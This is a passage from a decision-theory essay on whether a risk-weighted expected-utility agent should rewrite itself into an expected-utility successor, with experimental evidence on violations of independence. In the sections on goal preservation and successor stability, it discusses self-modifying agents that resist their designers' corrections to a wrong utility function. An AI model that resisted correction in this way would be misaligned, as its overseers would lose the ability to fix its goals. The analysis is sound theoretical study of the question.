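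The commenter also argues that most desires are stable, because an agent that cares about something will give a low score to any plan to stop caring about it. But the REU agent gives a high score to a plan that replaces its own way of ranking gambles. Whether this counts as giving up a goal depends on whether its goal included ranking gambles that way.

### If the goal is the ranking V

On one view, the agent's goal is to bring about the distribution over outcomes that it ranks highest. V then fully describes what the agent wants, and the rewrite serves this goal. In Pettigrew's two problems, for example, becoming an EU agent with utility min(x, 9) raises V. The successor's utility function is just a means of producing the right choices. Everitt and colleagues treat a realistic agent's changes of utility function the same way. A new function matters to such an agent only because of the actions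 it leads to.

In the tree for A and B, V ranks the million higher before the draw and the gamble higher after it, so anyone who says that V is the agent's goal has to explain why the earlier ranking should take priority.

Buchak describes two views of agency. On one, an agent is a series of momentary selves, each related to the others much as it is to other people. It can offer them incentives or remove their options, but it can't choose for them. On the other, the agent is the whole person over time, who chooses complete strategies. If the agent is the whole person, it makes sense to apply V once, to the complete plan. If it is a series of selves, the rewrite looks more like one self imposing its preferences on another.

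Even then, the later self may have little reason to object. Buchak imagines the two selves as separate people and points out that foresight can leave both worse off than they could have been. The same is true in the tree for A and B. The later self gets the whole million if the earlier self rewrites itself, but otherwise the earlier self will pay a small fee to lock in the million, and the later self will get a million less the fee. The later self would have liked the chance to gamble, but the earlier self would have foreseen this and prevented it anyway.

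### If the goal is u

The other answer is that the agent's goal is to get outcomes with high u, and that V is only how it pursues them when the result is uncertain. If so, the successor has a different goal.

For a risk-averse agent, the formula for φ never reverses u's ranking of two outcomes, although it can make the successor indifferent between them. It also changes how much each gain matters compared with the others. In the tree for A and B, the original agent values five million twice as much as one million, while the successor values them equally. If the successor made all of the agent's future choices, this would be a substantial loss of what the agent cared about.

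In Pettigrew's two problems, the rewrite lowers expected u from 8 to 6.5, because it gives up the chance of 19. This shows that the rewrite frustrates the agent's goal only if expected u is the right measure of how well a plan serves u, and the REU agent denies that it is. Someone who accepts that measure can agree with the REU agent that the goal is u and that the successor has a different goal, but still disagree about whether creating the successor was a good way to pursue u.

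### Is the risk function a desire, a method or a mistake?

The right answer depends on the status of r. If the agent wants security for its own sake, r is part of its goal, and V describes that goal better than u does. If r is a view about how to pursue u, the goal is u and the agent uses r only to choose means. If r is a mistake, the goal is still u, but the agent is choosing its successor by a faulty method.

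Buchak takes the risk function r to be a view about means. It sets how much weight an agent gives to what happens in worse states compared with better ones, and she separates it from how much the agent values each outcome and how likely it thinks each state is. Decision theory is about instrumental rationality, so an option's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) measures how well it serves the agent's aims.

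Pettigrew argues that an agent with this attitude is making a mistake. He treats the value an agent assigns to a gamble as an estimate of the utility the gamble will yield. Buchak illustrates his argument with a fair coin, a bet that pays 100 on heads, a bet that pays 100 on tails, and a sure 50. An EU agent values all three options at 50. An REU agent with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25 and the sure payment at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet yields 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the EU agent and 6,250 for the REU agent. The REU agent's estimates are therefore always further from the truth in this example.

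Buchak replies that the REU of a bet is meant to rank it against other options, not to estimate what it will pay. A risk-averse agent cares more about being right when things go badly than when they go well. Adding up squared errors treats all errors alike, which assumes the answer to the question in dispute. She concedes that her theory has a disadvantage here, because it can't describe the agent as simply trying to estimate values accurately. She seems right to judge rankings by their use, but then accuracy can't tell us whether an agent should keep its r.

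If r is a view about means, adopting φ turns a method into a goal. The original agent gave little weight to 19 because 19 was unlikely under its plan. The successor keeps that weight but not the reasoning about risk that produced it, so it gives 19 no extra weight even when 19 is certain.

Rewriting has worse consequences if the agent's risk function r is a mistake. An agent that recognized the mistake would drop r, keep its utility function u and maximize expected utility. It currently ranks that successor last of the four in Pettigrew's example. An agent that didn't recognize the mistake would build the effects of r into its successor's utility function φ. The successor's choices would satisfy independence, so nobody could correct it by pointing out a violation.

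### What people do when they can revise their choices

Experiments can show whether people regard their own violations of independence as mistakes, though they can't settle whether r is a mistake in an artificial agent. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of the Allais choices, showed them an argument for choosing the other way, and asked them to choose again. Violating independence remained the most common pattern. The sample was small, and the choices were hypothetical.

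A later repetition used real payments and 147 people. Before reading the arguments, 60 of them violated independence, and afterwards 61 did. The total barely changed because 32 people began to obey independence and 33 began to violate it. After the arguments, 50 of the 61 violations followed the pattern that Allais had defended, whereas the earlier violations were split fairly evenly between that pattern and its opposite.

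Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reach a conclusion closer to Savage's, who decided that his own Allais choices had been an error. Their experiment had 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and three stages:

1. Subjects saw general rules for choosing between lotteries, illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, they said whether they wanted it to make a choice for them or preferred to choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms, including independence, and six were the reverse of those axioms.
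2. They made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers had selected lotteries that were likely to produce violations.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine what a subject was paid. In the first stage, 83% selected independence and 14% selected its reverse. Of those who selected independence, 75% later violated it. The table shows how subjects responded to the conflicts, with transitivity (if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C) for comparison. In the remaining cases, subjects made other changes, most of which left a conflict.

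| Rule | Conflicts | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reverse of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Reverse of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |

Subjects who violated independence were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, which is some evidence that they saw the choices as mistakes. The difference was larger across all six axioms combined, with subjects changing their choices in 47% of conflicts and dropping the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck do not conclude that violations are mistakes in general.

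The results for the reversed rules give further reason for caution about independence. People changed their lottery choices to fit the reverse of independence in 24% of conflicts, not far below the 34% for independence itself, while nobody changed a choice to fit the reverse of transitivity. The comparison is rough because few subjects selected the reversed rules, and those who did may have been unusually confused. Still, some of the changes may reflect a willingness to go along with any selected rule. In a shorter online experiment on independence, people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to bring their choices into line with the axiom, which doesn't fit well with the idea that careful thought leads people to accept it.

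In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) use a similar procedure to measure attitudes to risk. They show people which of their choices conflict with axioms of expected utility and let them reconsider, because the original choices may contain mistakes.

Some people correct their violations and others defend them, and nearly half of the conflicts over independence in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment stayed unresolved. For an agent about to rewrite itself, these percentages matter less than whether it reflects before it calculates φ. If it would give up r after reflection, it should reflect first, because it will no longer have r to reconsider after the rewrite.

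### Why the successor would protect φ

The goal-preservation theorem applies to an EU successor, though not to the REU agent itself. Once the successor has φ, it will judge any further change by φ and reject changes that would lead it to choose worse by that standard. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they gave it the wrong utility function and later try to correct it. Like those designers, the REU agent may give its successor the wrong utility function, but it can't try to correct the mistake because the successor will have replaced it.

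Pettigrew's two problems show how the successor's choices could differ from the original agent's. The formula gives a φ that is flat above 9, so φ(9) and φ(19) are both 13. Suppose the successor faces a choice that the original agent left off its list, between 9 for certain and a gamble that pays 19 with probability p and 2 otherwise. Taken alone, the gamble has an REU of 2 + 17p², so the original agent would take it if p were above about 64%. The successor would refuse it for any p below 1, because it values 19 no more than 9 and values 2 less.

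If the successor expects to face only the two original problems, it is indifferent to any change that leaves its choices in them the same, so it would accept a better φ. Once it learns that it may also face the new choice, the need for a correction is clear, but it would refuse one because a version with a steeper φ might take a gamble that the successor considers bad.

The original agent can partly prevent this by choosing a different φ at the start. Many functions would lead the successor to carry out the same plan, so φ doesn't have to be flat above 9. If its slope there is k, φ(19) = 13 + 10k. The payoffs of a′ then have a total utility of 20 + 10k and those of b′ have 24.5, so the successor still picks b′ as long as k is below 0.45. The choice between a and b doesn't change, since neither has a payoff above 8.

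| Who is choosing | Chance of 19 needed to give up a certain 9 |
|---|---|
| Original agent, considering this choice alone | 64% |
| EU successor, slope of 0 above 9 | Never enough |
| EU successor, slope of 0.1 above 9 | 90% |
| EU successor, slope of 0.4 above 9 | 69% |
| EU successor with u | 41% |

As the slope approaches 0.45, the required chance falls towards 67%, so changing the slope above 9 can't quite reproduce the original agent's attitude to this gamble. But any positive slope removes the indifference between 9 and 19. Some risk functions avoid the problem altogether. If r(p) = (p + p²)/2, for example, the slope of r is never below 1/2, so every gain in u is at least half as large in φ.

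A steeper slope isn't always better, however. Suppose the original agent had thought of the new choice and given it a probability of 1%, with the other 99% divided equally between the two original problems. Applying V to complete plans, it would want its successor to gamble only if the chance of 19 were above about 98.9%, because r(p) = p² gives very little weight to a 1% chance of reaching 19. A slope of about 0.01 produces this threshold, while a slope of 0.4 would make the successor gamble far too readily. So the flat φ fits badly if we judge the new choice when it arrives, but fits well if we judge it as an unlikely part of the original plan. The same conflict between earlier and later judgements gave the agent a reason to rewrite itself.

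### What a resolute copy would do with a surprise

A resolute copy preserves the agent's goals whether they consist of V or of u, because it keeps both u and r. If something happens that its plan doesn't cover, it can go back to the original preferences. In the choice between a guaranteed 9 and the gamble, it could apply REU and take the gamble whenever the chance of winning is above 64%.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a surprise. Suppose the second of Pettigrew's problems arises, but a′ turns out to yield 18.99 instead of 19. If any departure from what the agent foresaw allows the copy to plan again, it will evaluate this problem on its own. Since a′ has an REU of about 7.75 and b′ an REU of 7.5, it will pick a′, which the plan was meant to prevent. No real situation exactly matches what the agent foresaw, so a copy with this much freedom would in practice behave like an unmodified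 agent.

The original agent could set a tolerance so that small differences don't count. It would then have to specify how large a difference must be to count, and the copy would have a reason to look for differences just above that limit whenever its old rule favoured deviating. A stricter approach is for the copy to ask what the original agent would have planned if it had foreseen the new problem. But this requires a probability for something the agent never considered, and the answer may depend heavily on that probability. If it were 1%, the copy would need a 98.9% chance of 19 before it gambled, much like a successor with a nearly flat φ.

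The copy can at least use a different probability for each surprise, while an expected-utility successor uses a single φ for all of them. The copy's advantage in preserving goals therefore depends on a good rule for when and how to replan, which is harder to write than a utility function.

### How stable the successor would be

Omohundro's account suggests that self-improving agents end up as EU agents and stay that way. Anna Salamon questions this in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* (a VNM-agent is an EU agent with a fixed utility function). She argues that the theorems behind this view rely on approximations that aren't quite true of real minds, much as some physics problems assume a frictionless plane. She suspects there are several simple mathematical descriptions of how to be a mind, each of which could be stable for a time.

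Salamon adds that such a pattern may be partly self-fulfilling. An agent that believes it should maximize expected utility may get better at doing so, while an agent that models itself on a different pattern may get better at that one. This is a guess, and as proof she would want a demonstration of other kinds of mind that also maintain themselves. Her tentative example is an economy. She doesn't know how an economy would protect itself, but she also doesn't know how an EU agent would keep parts of its own processing from adopting new goals.

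A resolute copy whose plan also covers later rewrites is a modest example of what Salamon is looking for. It violates independence and has no opportunity to abandon its plan. But it is stable because the original agent built it that way, and it stays stable only as long as its plan covers what happens.

Even an EU successor may not protect φ perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extend the model of Everitt and colleagues to agents that make small errors. They calculate how much value such an agent could lose from step t onwards, in the worst case. For an agent that may choose actions slightly below the best, by up to ε in expected value, the loss is

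min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step and 1/(1 − γ) is the most it could ever gain.

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. Damage that begins many steps from now looks small today, so an agent that tolerates small errors may accept a modification that will eventually ruin it. If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent could gain at most 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.7 by the fiftieth and the full 10 by the sixty-seventh.

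Errors in what the agent believes or wants don't grow this way. If the agent always chooses the action it rates best, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, however long it runs. Its losses are also bounded if it is slightly wrong about its environment or its discount rate. Such an agent protects its slightly wrong goals and beliefs, which keeps the errors from getting worse.

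For the REU agent, these results suggest that a small error in calculating φ is less dangerous than a successor that chooses carelessly when it can modify itself again. They don't help with the flat part of φ, where the gap between φ and u isn't small. The results also describe worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody outside can correct it. A real successor might drift much more slowly. But it wouldn't drift back to u, since nothing in the successor would favour changes toward u.
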